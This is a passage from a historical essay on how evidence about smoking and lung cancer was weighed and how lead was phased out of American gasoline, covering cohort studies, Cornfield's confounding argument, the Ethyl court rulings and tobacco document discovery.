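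Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn ran a larger study for the American Cancer Society. Beginning in January 1952, 22,000 of the society's volunteers recruited about 188,000 men aged 50 to 69 and recorded their smoking. The volunteers then checked which of the men they had recruited were still alive, and Hammond and Horn obtained death certificates for the others, as Mendes describes in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement*. After only 20 months, the results persuaded them that the link between smoking and lung cancer was causal. Both had been heavy cigarette smokers, but they had switched to pipes by the time they presented the findings in June 1954.

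After 44 months, the lung cancer death rate was 12.8 per 100,000 a year among men who had never smoked and 127.2 among those who had smoked only cigarettes, a ratio of 10 to 1. Burney also quoted a ratio of 64 to 1 for the heaviest smokers, counting only the best-confirmed cases. That figure is much less reliable, because those cases included only four men who had never smoked.

For men who had smoked a pack or more a day, the rate for confirmed cases was about 157 per 100,000 among those who still smoked and 60.5 among those who had stopped at least ten years earlier. The rate was 3.4 among men who had never smoked.

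By 1964, seven large cohort studies had found that smokers died of lung cancer at, on average, 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The lowest ratio in any of the seven was 4.9. Odds ratios in the 25 earlier case-control studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4, with a combined odds ratio of 5.43, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The cohort studies therefore gave much more consistent estimates, and showed a larger effect than the average case-control study had.

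### Could something else explain the link?

Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician, was suspicious because smokers in both cohorts were dying more often from a wide variety of diseases, many of which nobody had expected to share a cause with cancer. Neither cohort was a random sample, so a subtle bias in who took part might have made smokers look unhealthy. Alternatively, people who avoid cigarettes might be tougher, or smoking might speed up ageing in general.

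These doubts were reasonable, but they fit the numbers badly. In Hammond and Horn's study, regular cigarette smokers died from all causes at about 1.6 times the rate expected from men who had never smoked, but their lung cancer rate was about ten times as high. General frailty should not raise the rate of one disease so much more than the overall death rate. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) used fifty years of data on the British doctors to examine 13 types of cancer for which an international agency had found only sparse or inconsistent evidence of a link to smoking. Taken together, the 638 deaths from these cancers were unrelated to smoking. If non-smokers were hardier in general, they should have died less often from these cancers too.

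Air pollution could not explain the pattern either. A 1955 news report, *Cause of Lung Cancer*, noted that Hammond and Horn had found high rates among smokers and low rates among non-smokers in both big cities and rural areas. Pollution might still have added some risk in the cities.

R. A. Fisher, a geneticist and one of the founders of modern statistics, raised the hardest objection. He suggested that genes might influence both whether people smoke and whether they get cancer. In that case smokers would have more lung cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. Fisher pointed to a study of the smoking habits of identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes, so if their habits are more alike than those of fraternal twins, genes probably affect smoking. That supports only half of his theory, because it does not show that the same genes cause lung cancer.

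Fisher's gene would be a confounder, a third factor that produces a link between exposure and disease without the exposure causing the disease. The surest way to rule out confounders is to assign the exposure at random, but researchers could not make thousands of people smoke for thirty years.

Jerome Cornfield, an American statistician, and several colleagues replied in 1959. They asked how common such a factor would have to be.

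Suppose that cigarettes are harmless and that a gene multiplies anyone's risk of lung cancer by *r*. Call the share of smokers who carry the gene *p*₁ and the share of non-smokers who carry it *p*₀. If a person without the gene has a risk of 1 unit, the average risk is 1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₁ among smokers and 1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₀ among non-smokers. The relative risk that researchers would observe is

RR = [1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₁] / [1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₀]

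If 60% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry the gene, and the gene multiplies risk by 10, smokers will appear to have 3.4 times the risk of non-smokers. The apparent ratio rises to 5.5 if the gene multiplies risk by 100, and to 5.95 if it multiplies risk by 1,000. However dangerous the gene is, the ratio never reaches 6, which is 60% divided by 10%. The ordinary risk that everyone shares (the 1 in each bracket) always keeps the ratio below *p*₁/*p*₀.

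So a gene that alone explains a relative risk of 14 must be at least 14 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 7% of non-smokers carried it, at least 98% of smokers would have to, and if 8% of non-smokers did, the figure for smokers would be 112%, which is impossible. The gene would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least 14, because even if every smoker and no non-smoker carried it, the observed ratio would only equal the gene's own effect on risk.

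Cornfield's inequality set a minimum for how much more common such a gene would have to be among smokers to explain the whole link, and nobody had found a gene that came close. The inequality does not rule out such a gene, or one that explains part of the link while cigarettes explain the rest. The argument is also weaker for smaller effects. For the 1.6-fold difference in deaths from all causes, a confounder would need to be only 1.6 times as common among smokers, which is easy to imagine.

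Fisher's theory also fit poorly with other facts. A population's genes change very little in 25 years, yet recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales had risen fifteenfold. People who stop smoking keep the same genes, but their risk falls. A defender of the theory could answer that people who manage to quit are genetically different from those who can't, but he would then have to assume a second coincidence, that the genes that help people quit also lower their risk of lung cancer.

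### Mice, autopsies and smoke

The population studies could not show how cigarettes cause tumours. In 1950, arsenic was the only carcinogen Doll and Hill could name in tobacco smoke, and they wondered whether it came from insecticide used on the crop.

Angel Roffo, an Argentine researcher, had produced tumours on rabbits with tobacco tar in the 1930s, but critics objected that he had burned the tobacco at unrealistic temperatures. Wynder and Graham used a machine that imitated human smoking to produce the tar for their mouse experiments, which alarmed the cigarette makers in 1953. They painted the tar on the mice for an average of 71 weeks, and about half of the animals developed tumours, according to Thun. Clarence Little, who spoke for the industry's research committee, answered that animals made to inhale smoke had not developed the usual human form of lung cancer. He was right about the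 inhalation experiments. Painting tar on a mouse's back is also very different from a person inhaling smoke, so the painting experiments could show only that the tar was able to cause cancer.

Chemists supplied part of the explanation by identifying benzpyrene and related compounds in cigarette smoke. Benzpyrene also occurs in soot, and doctors had long known that chimney sweeps developed cancer of the scrotum.

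Other researchers studied the airways, where tiny hairs called cilia normally sweep mucus and trapped dirt up and out of the lungs. Anderson Hilding damaged the cilia in the airways of freshly killed calves and watched smoke particles collect at the damaged spots. According to Proctor, Hilding also found that smoking deadened the cilia in just the parts of the lung where cancers most often arise. Oscar Auerbach examined about 25,000 slices of airway tissue from 117 dead patients and found precancerous changes in smokers, including some who had died of other causes.

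Findings in calves might not apply to people, and the changes Auerbach found might never have become tumours. But these experiments had different weaknesses from the population studies. A hidden gene that made people likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer could not explain why tar gave mice cancer, and differences between mice and humans did not affect the studies that counted deaths among doctors. In 1959 Burney called smoking the principal cause of the increase in lung cancer, though he admitted that nobody had traced the whole path from smoke to tumour in a human being.

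Expert bodies had already reached similar conclusions. In 1957 a study group set up by two American health charities and two government institutes judged the case proved "beyond reasonable doubt", and Britain's Medical Research Council called the relationship direct cause and effect. Cornfield and his colleagues thought only tobacco's popularity and the industry behind it kept the question open. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), they wrote that such evidence about a new product "would generally be regarded as beyond dispute".

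### Most people had heard, and many were not convinced

In January 1954, 83% of Americans told Gallup that they had recently heard or read that cigarettes might cause lung cancer, and only 41% believed it. By June, 90% had heard the claim, but the share who believed it had not grown, at 39%.

The table below shows how people answered when Gallup asked whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. The 1963 and 1964 figures come from Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018), in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*.

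| Date | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 41% | 31% | 29% |
| June 1957 | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| July 1958 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| May 1960 | 50% | 28% | 21% |
| July 1963 | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 17% | 21% |
| July 1969 | 70% | 11% | 18% |
| August 1977 | 81% | 11% | 9% |

People who rejected the link between smoking and lung cancer were never a majority. Through the 1950s, at least about a quarter of Americans had no opinion, which suited the industry's message that scientists had not settled the question. Belief in the link did not pass 80% until 1977, more than 25 years after the first large studies.

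Doctors had less excuse. Only a third of them called smoking a major cause of lung cancer in the 1960 poll, although the case-control studies had been available for ten years and the cohort results for six. Burney's article had appeared in their own association's journal a few months before the poll.

Proctor puts much of the blame on the cigarette makers, and one of the industry's own tests supports him. In 1973 its lobbying body had researchers question viewers before and after a film it had made about smoking and health. The share who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9% to 57.1%. A single film could therefore weaken that belief even after years of official warnings, though the test doesn't show how long the effect lasted because it measured opinions right after a screening.

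Other obstacles would have slowed acceptance of the finding even if the tobacco companies had kept quiet. Thun thinks many doctors and scientists resisted it because they smoked. About 80% of men in Britain smoked in 1950 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*), and such a common habit did not look deadly. Counting patients was also an unfamiliar way to find the cause of a disease. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted an early case-control study by Morton Levin only after receiving the larger study with Graham's name on it.

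### The official reports of 1962 and 1964

In November 1956 a London doctor asked the Royal College of Physicians, one of Britain's most prestigious medical bodies, to make a statement about smoking. Its president, Lord Brain, refused a month later. He assumed that every doctor already knew about Doll and Hill's work, and he doubted that the college should tell the public what to do. Berridge (2007), in *Medicine and the Public*, considers this typical of the profession at the time.

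Robert Platt, who succeeded Russell Brain as president of the Royal College of Physicians in 1957, wanted to modernise the profession. George Godber, the government's deputy chief medical officer, who was frustrated by his own ministry's inaction, joined the chest physician Charles Fletcher in persuading Platt to address smoking. The college formed a committee in 1959 and published *Smoking and Health* in 1962. Its conclusion that cigarettes cause lung cancer was not new, since a health minister had endorsed Doll and Hill's findings in 1957. Berridge argues that the report mattered because doctors were now willing to speak directly to the public and the government about personal habits.

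Even so, the government moved slowly. It earned a great deal from tobacco tax, and politicians worried about lecturing voters on a habit that most men enjoyed. It banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, and health warnings appeared on packets in 1971.

In the United States, three health organisations wrote to President Kennedy in June 1961 to ask for a national commission. The new Surgeon General, Luther Terry, appointed a committee whose members he hoped nobody could accuse of bias. The committee spent more than a year reviewing the evidence, including cohort studies of 1,123,000 men, and reported on 11 January 1964 that cigarette smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men. The evidence for women was less extensive but pointed the same way.

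Proctor calls the report an anticlimax, which is fair for lung cancer in men, because the main studies were years old and Burney had said much the same in 1959. But scientists had still been arguing about what evidence could justify the word "cause" without experiments on people. The committee openly set out five tests: whether different studies agreed, how strong the link was, how specific it was to the disease, whether the smoking came first, and whether the explanation fitted everything else scientists knew. Specificity was an awkward test for a product linked to so many diseases, and no single test was decisive, but readers could see how the committee had reached its verdict and where they might disagree.

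The committee also considered two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among the company's workers, who smoked heavily as a group. It dismissed both for "major defects". The company had compared its employees with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and it had not recorded which workers smoked. Robert Kehoe had similarly drawn reassurance about lead from people fit enough to work.

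The public responded more than the specialists did. Belief that smoking causes lung cancer rose by only three points between mid-1957 and July 1963, then by nine points in eight months. Earlier polls had fluctuated by several points, so some of the rise may be noise, but belief did not fall back afterwards. Burney's article had told doctors much the same thing in 1959 without a comparable effect on the public. The committee's independence and the publicity its report received probably explain the difference.

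It is harder to say how much either report reduced smoking. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) dates the steady fall in the proportion of adults who smoke to about the time of the two reports. But cigarette sales per adult peaked in 1963 in the United States and only around the late 1970s in Britain, where the official warning had come first. Even in the United States, consumption per adult wavered until the early 1970s, then fell to about 1,200 cigarettes a year in 2012, from a peak of about 4,400. The U.S. Surgeon General's 2014 history credits that fall to taxes, limits on advertising, nicotine medicines and legal settlements as well as to official reports. Because lung cancer takes decades to develop, the death rate from it among American men did not peak until 1990.

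## Law that acts before proof is complete: how lead left gasoline

Clair Patterson published his main article on lead in 1965, but people who believed it could not avoid breathing exhaust. Smokers who believed the Surgeon General's 1964 report could at least stop buying cigarettes. Refiners kept increasing the amount of lead they put into gasoline until the early 1970s (Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). By then, American cars were releasing about 200,000 tons of lead a year.

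In December 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the legal power over fuel additives that the Surgeon General had lacked in 1925. Section 211 of the Clean Air Act let the agency control or prohibit an additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare" or if they would seriously impair a pollution-control device that cars used or soon would use. Representative Staggers of West Virginia assured a colleague that the health clause would let the government order lead out of gasoline for the first time, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011). EPA used both clauses, which required very different evidence.

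### Unleaded fuel for catalytic converters

A car's catalytic converter passes hot exhaust over a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal, which helps carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal and stops it working. By the early 1970s, carmakers preferred to use converters to meet new federal limits on carbon monoxide and smog, so they needed drivers to be able to buy unleaded fuel.

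This set the carmakers against the lead producers, though both had gained from tetraethyl lead for decades. Leaded fuel would ruin the catalytic converters that carmakers relied on to comply with the law. The lead producers had long faced critics in universities and public health, but now a large industry also needed unleaded fuel.

In January 1973 EPA required fuel sellers to offer gasoline with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, compared with up to 4 grams in leaded fuel. In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban on leaded fuel in cars with catalytic converters, as it later noted in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (D.C. Cir. 1980). EPA had to show that lead damages converters, not that it had hurt anyone. Engineers could test for converter damage directly, and Robert Kehoe's decades of research on lead workers had no bearing on it.

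Mielke finds it ironic that lead was removed from gasoline because it damaged catalytic converters, but the converter rule did little about the cars already on the road. In March 1976 about 90% of American gasoline still contained lead, although most 1975 and 1976 models had converters. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the separate health rule, wanted to cut lead faster than drivers were replacing old cars. They also wanted the health rule in place in case engineers found a way to meet the pollution limits with leaded fuel, which would have removed the case for unleaded fuel. Countries that did not require converters would also need a health reason to cut lead.

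### Two proposals and seven questions

David Hanson was in his first full-time job when EPA put him in charge of the health rule. Kenneth Bridbord, a young doctor, took over the health assessment more or less by accident, after the agency needed a physician at a press conference and its senior health official was unavailable. Early in 1972 a lobbyist for an additive manufacturer offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary.

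EPA published its first proposal on 23 February 1972. Its scientists argued that lead begins to disrupt the body's production of heme, a component of blood, when blood lead exceeds about 40 micrograms per decilitre. From an equation relating lead in air to lead in blood, they argued that more people would exceed that level where the air held over 2 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, as it did in many cities. Most of that lead came from cars, so EPA proposed to limit lead in gasoline enough to bring the air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre.

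The weakest step was from air to blood. People who breathe the same air can eat very different amounts of lead, and the studies behind the equation had not accounted for this. The director of the White House science office told EPA that blood lead showed no correlation with air lead at the levels people ordinarily breathed.

EPA had paid the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, for a review it expected to be independent, but several of the panel's members, consultants and contributors had worked for oil and lead-additive companies or received their support. The lead industry used the panel's reassuring 1972 report in public relations, and a senior official at the Interior Department cited it against EPA. EPA decided not to base its own health assessment on the report. But the panel had also reported average lead concentrations in city dust of 1,636 parts per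 million in residential areas and 2,413 in commercial ones, and judges later relied on those figures to reject one of the industry's arguments.

At the public hearings, oil companies warned that the rule could close as many as 50 refineries. Bridbord and Hanson know of only one small, old refinery that closed, supposedly because of the lead rules. Opponents also objected that refiners might replace lead with compounds that cause cancer, and that nobody had documented a link between lead in gasoline and lead in children's blood.

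EPA responded by publishing seven questions that Bridbord had written for scientists and other government agencies. One was about how dangerous settled lead dust was for children. The answers showed the limits of the air-to-blood equation and pointed to better evidence. Dirt near busy roads could contain thousands of parts per million of lead, and young children put dirt and dust in their mouths. EPA therefore dropped the air threshold in its second proposal, on 10 January 1973. The agency now argued that it should reduce the total lead coming from cars, because exhaust added to the lead people already took in from food and paint.

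Other departments still objected. Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, wrote that there was "no firm evidence at this time" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. Bridbord and Hanson think his department resented losing staff and authority to EPA. They also acknowledge that it had a better reason to resist, because lead paint caused the worst poisonings and health officials feared losing money and attention for that problem. One EPA official called Bridbord and Hanson "sacrificial lambs". They credit John Sawhill, the deputy director of the White House budget office, with keeping the rule alive.

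The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, then asked the appeals court to make EPA decide. In late October 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, the court gave the agency 30 days to decide but did not tell it what to decide. EPA issued the health rule on 28 November, though Bridbord and Hanson give the date as 6 December.

Refiners had to reduce lead in stages to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979, counting all their gasoline, leaded and unleaded. An earlier version of EPA's rule had allowed 1.25 grams per leaded gallon. The two limits allow the same amount of lead if 40% of gasoline is leaded. But if the leaded share fell to 25%, a refiner could put 2 grams in each leaded gallon and still meet the average. The rule therefore capped total lead, but the cap would not fall further as old cars disappeared.

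### What "will endanger" means

Additive manufacturers and refiners challenged the rule, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck it down two to one in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (January 1975). Judge Wilkey held that EPA had to show first that car exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and then that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. He thought the only convincing evidence of future harm was harm that had already happened.

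EPA asked all nine judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 19 March 1976 they upheld the rule by five votes to four. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town and still leave it unscathed, so a law about danger must let officials act before anyone is hurt.

Ethyl, the best-known additive manufacturer, argued that the harm should at least be probable. Wright replied that danger depends on how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is, so a worse harm justifies acting at a lower probability. Another court had recently ordered a mining company to stop dumping asbestos-like waste in Lake Superior within a reasonable time. That court acted on an unproven medical theory because the possible harm was cancer. Wright thought EPA's evidence about lead was considerably stronger than the evidence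 in that case.

Ethyl also argued that EPA could regulate lead from exhaust only if it was dangerous "in and of itself". Wright imagined a person with 30 micrograms per decilitre of blood lead from the air and another 30 from food, where neither amount would be dangerous alone but the total of 60 would be. He compared Ethyl's test to asking what the fifteenth sleeping pill contributes to a suicide. He said the test would prevent EPA from ever regulating lead on health grounds, because almost no single source was dangerous by itself.

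Wright then explained why researchers could not be certain. Exhaust emissions had been at their current level for at most 15 to 20 years, so nobody had yet been exposed to that level for a lifetime. Researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison or easily separate exhaust from other sources, and they could not ethically poison people in an experiment. He therefore allowed EPA to rely on many studies that were suggestive but individually inconclusive.

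Kehoe had demanded that critics show an actual hazard before sales stopped. After the ruling, EPA needed only a rational case that the risk was significant, and a company challenging the rule had to show that EPA's judgement was irrational. But manufacturers still did not have to prove that their product was safe, a requirement Joseph Aub had wanted in 1925. The ruling did not force regulators to be cautious either, and Wright wrote that the court might well have upheld a decision not to restrict lead.

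### The dissent's case

By 1976 Wilkey thought the argument over the meaning of "will endanger" was largely semantic, and he concentrated on EPA's evidence and procedure. At least 218 people and organisations had commented earlier in the process, but EPA published its third and final health paper on the same day as the rule, eight months after the formal comment period closed. The paper relied on studies of children in Newark, Chicago, Philadelphia and Rochester that researchers had presented in October or had not yet published. In May the Newark researchers had found no significant link between children's blood lead and traffic, but by November they had added more children to the study and found one.

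Wilkey found only one substantial critique of the draft paper, from the additive manufacturer Nalco. Scientists in other departments had harshly criticised the first two papers but did not comment on the third.

The majority answered that EPA had made the significant new research available before issuing the rule, and that Ethyl had obtained much of it through a freedom of information lawsuit. Chief Judge Bazelon voted with the majority but complained that EPA's records were so disorganised that he would ordinarily have sent the case back. Judge MacKinnon dissented, blaming the 30-day deadline, and wanted EPA to take comments on the new studies and then decide again. This was the best part of the dissent. Critics had long complained that the lead industry controlled the evidence and gave outsiders little chance to check it, and EPA should have opened its own key studies to criticism too.

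Wilkey's demand for proof of past harm is less persuasive. He said to look for it in the fifty years of leaded gasoline use, but nearly everyone had been exposed during those years. He also cited Staggers, who had told the House that officials could act if they had "proven this by facts". Wright replied that the House bill required specific findings and that Congress dropped this requirement from the final law.

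The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 1976, and the health rule took effect.

### Blood lead falls with gasoline lead

In a natural experiment, researchers measure what happens after an event outside their control changes people's exposure. The second national health survey ran from February 1976 to February 1980, as refiners were reducing lead in gasoline. It sampled people aged six months to 74 years from American households. Kathryn Mahaffey, a government scientist, had asked for the survey to include blood lead tests.

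Average blood lead fell 36.7%, from 15.8 to 10.0 micrograms per decilitre, according to the CDC's *Blood-Lead Levels in U.S. Population*. It fell in both sexes and in every race and age group.

The survey tested different people over time, so the average could have fallen even if nobody's blood lead had changed. For example, later samples might have included fewer city dwellers or more people from richer households. Researchers at the CDC, the federal public health agency, found that the fall was not explained by differences in season, income, region or urban and rural sampling, or by laboratory error or chance. The clearest change in the environment was the reduced use of lead in gasoline, which three separate sets of data confirmed, and blood lead had fallen in step with it.

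Lead in gasoline and lead in blood could still have fallen together by coincidence, and exposure to lead from food and paint was declining as well. Evidence from other countries makes coincidence less likely because they removed lead at different times. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) added 38 reports to an earlier review of 17 studies, which had found a median correlation of 0.94 between the two. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while gasoline lead stayed the same, so other sources, or better laboratory methods, must sometimes matter. In Mumbai, blood lead barely changed although the lead in each litre of gasoline fell by about half. This is consistent with a link, since people were burning about twice as much gasoline and the total lead released was roughly constant.

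The American survey could not separate the effect of the converter rule from that of the health rule, but it supplied much of the evidence that Wilkey had found missing. If exhaust contributed only a trivial amount of lead to people's bodies, their blood lead should not have fallen by more than a third after lead from exhaust was reduced.

The phase-down also made it easier to study low levels of lead. Bridbord and Hanson point out that almost all American children once had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers could not have identified harm at lower levels. Angrand and colleagues put the share of young children above that level at nearly 80% in the late 1970s, which still left relatively few for comparison. By the early 1990s the share was below 5%. If regulators had waited for proof of harm at these lower levels, they might never have got it.

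### From attempted relaxation to a 90% cut

The companies that profited from lead tried to reverse the phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group. The 1982 attempt came when the federal government was trying to reduce regulation generally. Bridbord and Hanson give much of the credit for defeating such efforts to Joel Schwartz, an EPA analyst whose work included the comparison of blood lead with gasoline lead. EPA had been defending a prediction in 1973, but by 1982 anyone who wanted to allow more lead had to explain why blood lead would not rise again.

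That October, EPA tightened the rule instead. It set a limit of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, so total lead would fall as sales of leaded fuel fell. Small refiners sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld parts of the regulations and struck down others in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983).

| Rule | Lead limit |
|---|---|
| Unleaded fuel for converter cars, issued January 1973 | 0.05 grams per gallon |
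| Health rule of 1973, final stage planned for 1979 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over all gasoline |
| October 1982 rule | 1.10 grams per leaded gallon |
| From July 1985 | 0.5 grams per leaded gallon |
| From January 1986 | 0.1 grams per leaded gallon |

Some states wanted to go further. Minnesota's legislature tried to ban leaded gasoline, but federal law prevented it, so the legislature petitioned Congress. Mielke spoke for the state at a hearing in June 1984. Ethyl employees had argued in 1974 that nearly all the lead in dirt around houses came from paint. Mielke had found far more lead in garden soil in central Baltimore than on the outskirts, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Heavier traffic could explain the difference, but the city centre could also have had more old paint, so the pattern alone did not show whether the lead came from gasoline or paint.

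In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), EPA economists estimated what a stricter limit would be worth. The agency announced the final two cuts in March 1985 and predicted that in 1986 alone they would bring the blood lead of 172,000 children below 25 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which the CDC advised further testing. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) put the benefits at more than $1 billion a year. Much of this economic case did not depend on the disputed health evidence. About $900 million a year came from lower vehicle maintenance costs, because leaded fuel fouled spark plugs and corroded exhaust systems.

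EPA also estimated that the 0.1 gram limit could prevent more than 5,000 deaths in 1986 by lowering blood pressure in white men aged 40 to 59. It did not use this estimate to justify the rule because the studies were too new. EPA was therefore more careful with recent evidence than it had been in 1973.

The health rule also helped protect the converters. Leaded fuel was often cheaper, and about 16% of drivers whose cars needed unleaded fuel were using leaded. EPA hoped the new limit would narrow the price difference. Some owners of older cars and farm machinery feared their engines needed lead, but the US Army ran 7,600 vehicles on unleaded fuel for three years without unusual problems. EPA still allowed 0.1 grams, slightly more than the 0.04 to 0.07 grams that tests suggested would protect such engines, according to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986).

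Refiners could trade their allowances. A refinery could make a gallon with 1.3 grams of lead if it paid another to make one with 0.9, since the two averaged 1.1. From 1985 refiners could also cut lead early and save the unused allowances for later, which EPA expected to reduce their costs by more than $200 million over three years.

The EPA (2018) reviewed 15 of its economic analyses, which had cost about $10 million in total to prepare, and credited the lead study with the largest increase in net benefits, $6.7 billion. Economic analysis can favour the industry when officials can estimate the cost of a rule more easily than the harm it prevents. For leaded gasoline, the blood lead survey had made the harm much easier to estimate.

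Some refiners replaced lead with the compound MTBE, which then polluted groundwater that cities used for drinking. McGarity (2019) treats this as a serious regulatory failure alongside the success with lead. Before EPA banned an additive, the 1970 law required it to consider whether the emissions from substitutes would be as dangerous, but not whether fuel containing them could leak into the ground.

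Hair samples confirm how far lead exposure has fallen. Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026), in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, measured lead in 47 samples from people in the Salt Lake City area, including hair that families had kept since as early as 1916. The average was 60.5 parts per million in the 1960s, 49.7 in the 1970s and 14.9 in the 1980s. By 2020–2024 it was 0.5, about a hundredth of the 1970s level.

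The sample is small, with fewer than 11 people in every period before 2020. The area also had two large lead smelters, so Cerling and colleagues credit the fall to several changes, including the switch to unleaded gasoline. The smelters had shut by 1972, though, and the steepest drop came between the 1970s and 1980s, when EPA was phasing down leaded fuel. Old smelter dust could have delayed some of the decline, but the timing fits the phasedown well. Lead in hair then kept falling for more than thirty years, probably in part because lead that cars had already released remained in soil and dust.

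## Court-ordered disclosure: what company documents changed

The scientists who challenged leaded gasoline and cigarettes could measure lead in ice or count deaths among doctors, but they could not read what the manufacturers were writing to one another about the results. When someone sues a company, an American court can force it to hand over such papers during discovery, the stage before trial when each side can require the other to produce documents and answer questions under oath.

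Two rules let a company withhold some of its papers. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice, so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers. The work-product rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Neither rule lets a company hide a fact by telling it to a lawyer. If a chemist finds a carcinogen in cigarette smoke, copying the results to the legal department doesn't make them privileged.

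A client also loses the privilege by using a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a continuing crime or fraud. This crime-fraud exception is hard to apply because the best evidence of the fraud may be in the papers the company is withholding. Judges usually ask for some other evidence of fraud first, and may then read the disputed papers in private. Someone who tells a lawyer about a past crime to prepare a defence keeps the privilege.

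### Forty years of lawsuits, few documents

The first smoker sued in 1954, and the tobacco companies produced virtually no internal documents for the next three decades, according to Walburn (1999), *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*. Roberta Walburn was one of Minnesota's lawyers in its case against the industry, so she is hardly neutral, but the court records support her on this point.

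The early cases depended on whether smoking had caused the illness and whether the manufacturer could have foreseen it. In 1960 a Louisiana jury found for R.J. Reynolds in a case about a smoker named Lartigue, who had developed cancer. The judge was sure the jurors had not believed that cigarettes were the cause. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1963 and remarked that a manufacturer did not have to insure people "against the unknowable". *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) points out that Reynolds already had in its files a 1953 survey linking heavy smoking to lung cancer. Nobody can know what a jury would have made of such papers, so the article is too confident in saying they would surely have changed the verdict, but the survey would have been strong evidence on what Reynolds could foresee.

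The tobacco companies also made suing them ruinously expensive. They contested every request for documents, questioned witnesses across the country, and obtained confidentiality orders that stopped one smoker's lawyers from sharing documents with another's. In 1988 a lawyer for Reynolds wrote that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend all of its money.

Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, sued tobacco companies in 1983. Her case was the first to make them release a significant quantity of confidential papers, and it and other suits of the 1980s produced about 1.7 million pages. In 1988 a jury awarded her widower $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. In a companion case, Judge H. Lee Sarokin found enough evidence of fraud to set aside the industry's claims of privilege. The appeals court cancelled that ruling on procedural grounds and removed him from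 the case. After ten years, the law firm behind both suits asked to withdraw because it could no longer afford them.

In 1994, Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had worked for lawyers representing the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of documents from the company and its British affiliates. That was about three times as many pages as the company had produced in all previous litigation. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to the documents in 1995.

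### How Minnesota obtained 35 million pages

Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the tobacco industry in August 1994 to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. By then the companies' main defence was that everybody knew the risks and smokers had chosen to take them. That argument was weaker against a state, which had paid many of the bills for smokers' choices. A state could also sustain a long lawsuit much more easily than a sick smoker could.

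Many lawyers thought the Cipollone papers and the leak had already given them all the evidence they needed. The companies offered Minnesota only the documents they had produced in earlier cases, but the state's lawyers refused the offer.

| Company | Pages produced before the Minnesota suit | Pages produced in Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | More than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | About 140,000 | More than 6 million |
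| British-American Tobacco group | None | Several million |

The defendants together eventually produced about 35 million pages, roughly twenty times as many as in the suits of the 1980s. They resisted throughout. Ciresi and colleagues recount that the defendants' lawyers claimed not to understand terms such as "smoking and health" and "addictive".

So many pages would have been of little use without an index. The companies' lawyers had been indexing the documents since the 1980s, and Reynolds alone had spent $90 million on its index. Minnesota asked for the indexes, but the companies argued that they were protected as lawyers' work product. The trial judge, Kenneth Fitzpatrick, separated facts from opinions. He let the companies withhold their lawyers' comments on a document but required them to disclose its number, date, author, recipient, type and title.

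He justified the order by calculating that five lawyers, each working twelve hours a day and spending one minute on each page, would need nine years to read the nine million pages then expected. At that rate, 35 million pages would take about 37 years. The fight over the indexes lasted sixteen months and reached the US Supreme Court, which declined to help the companies.

Minnesota's lawyers still read the documents page by page, including thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. They copied only 1–2% of what the companies sent to a warehouse in Minneapolis. The indexes also helped them challenge the companies' privilege claims over withheld papers.

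Some documents suggested that lawyers had been managing the tobacco industry's science. In notes from a 1978 meeting, an official at the cigarette maker Lorillard complained that the industry had "abdicated" the direction of research to lawyers. That year a senior official at the industry's Council for Tobacco Research suggested renaming it the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

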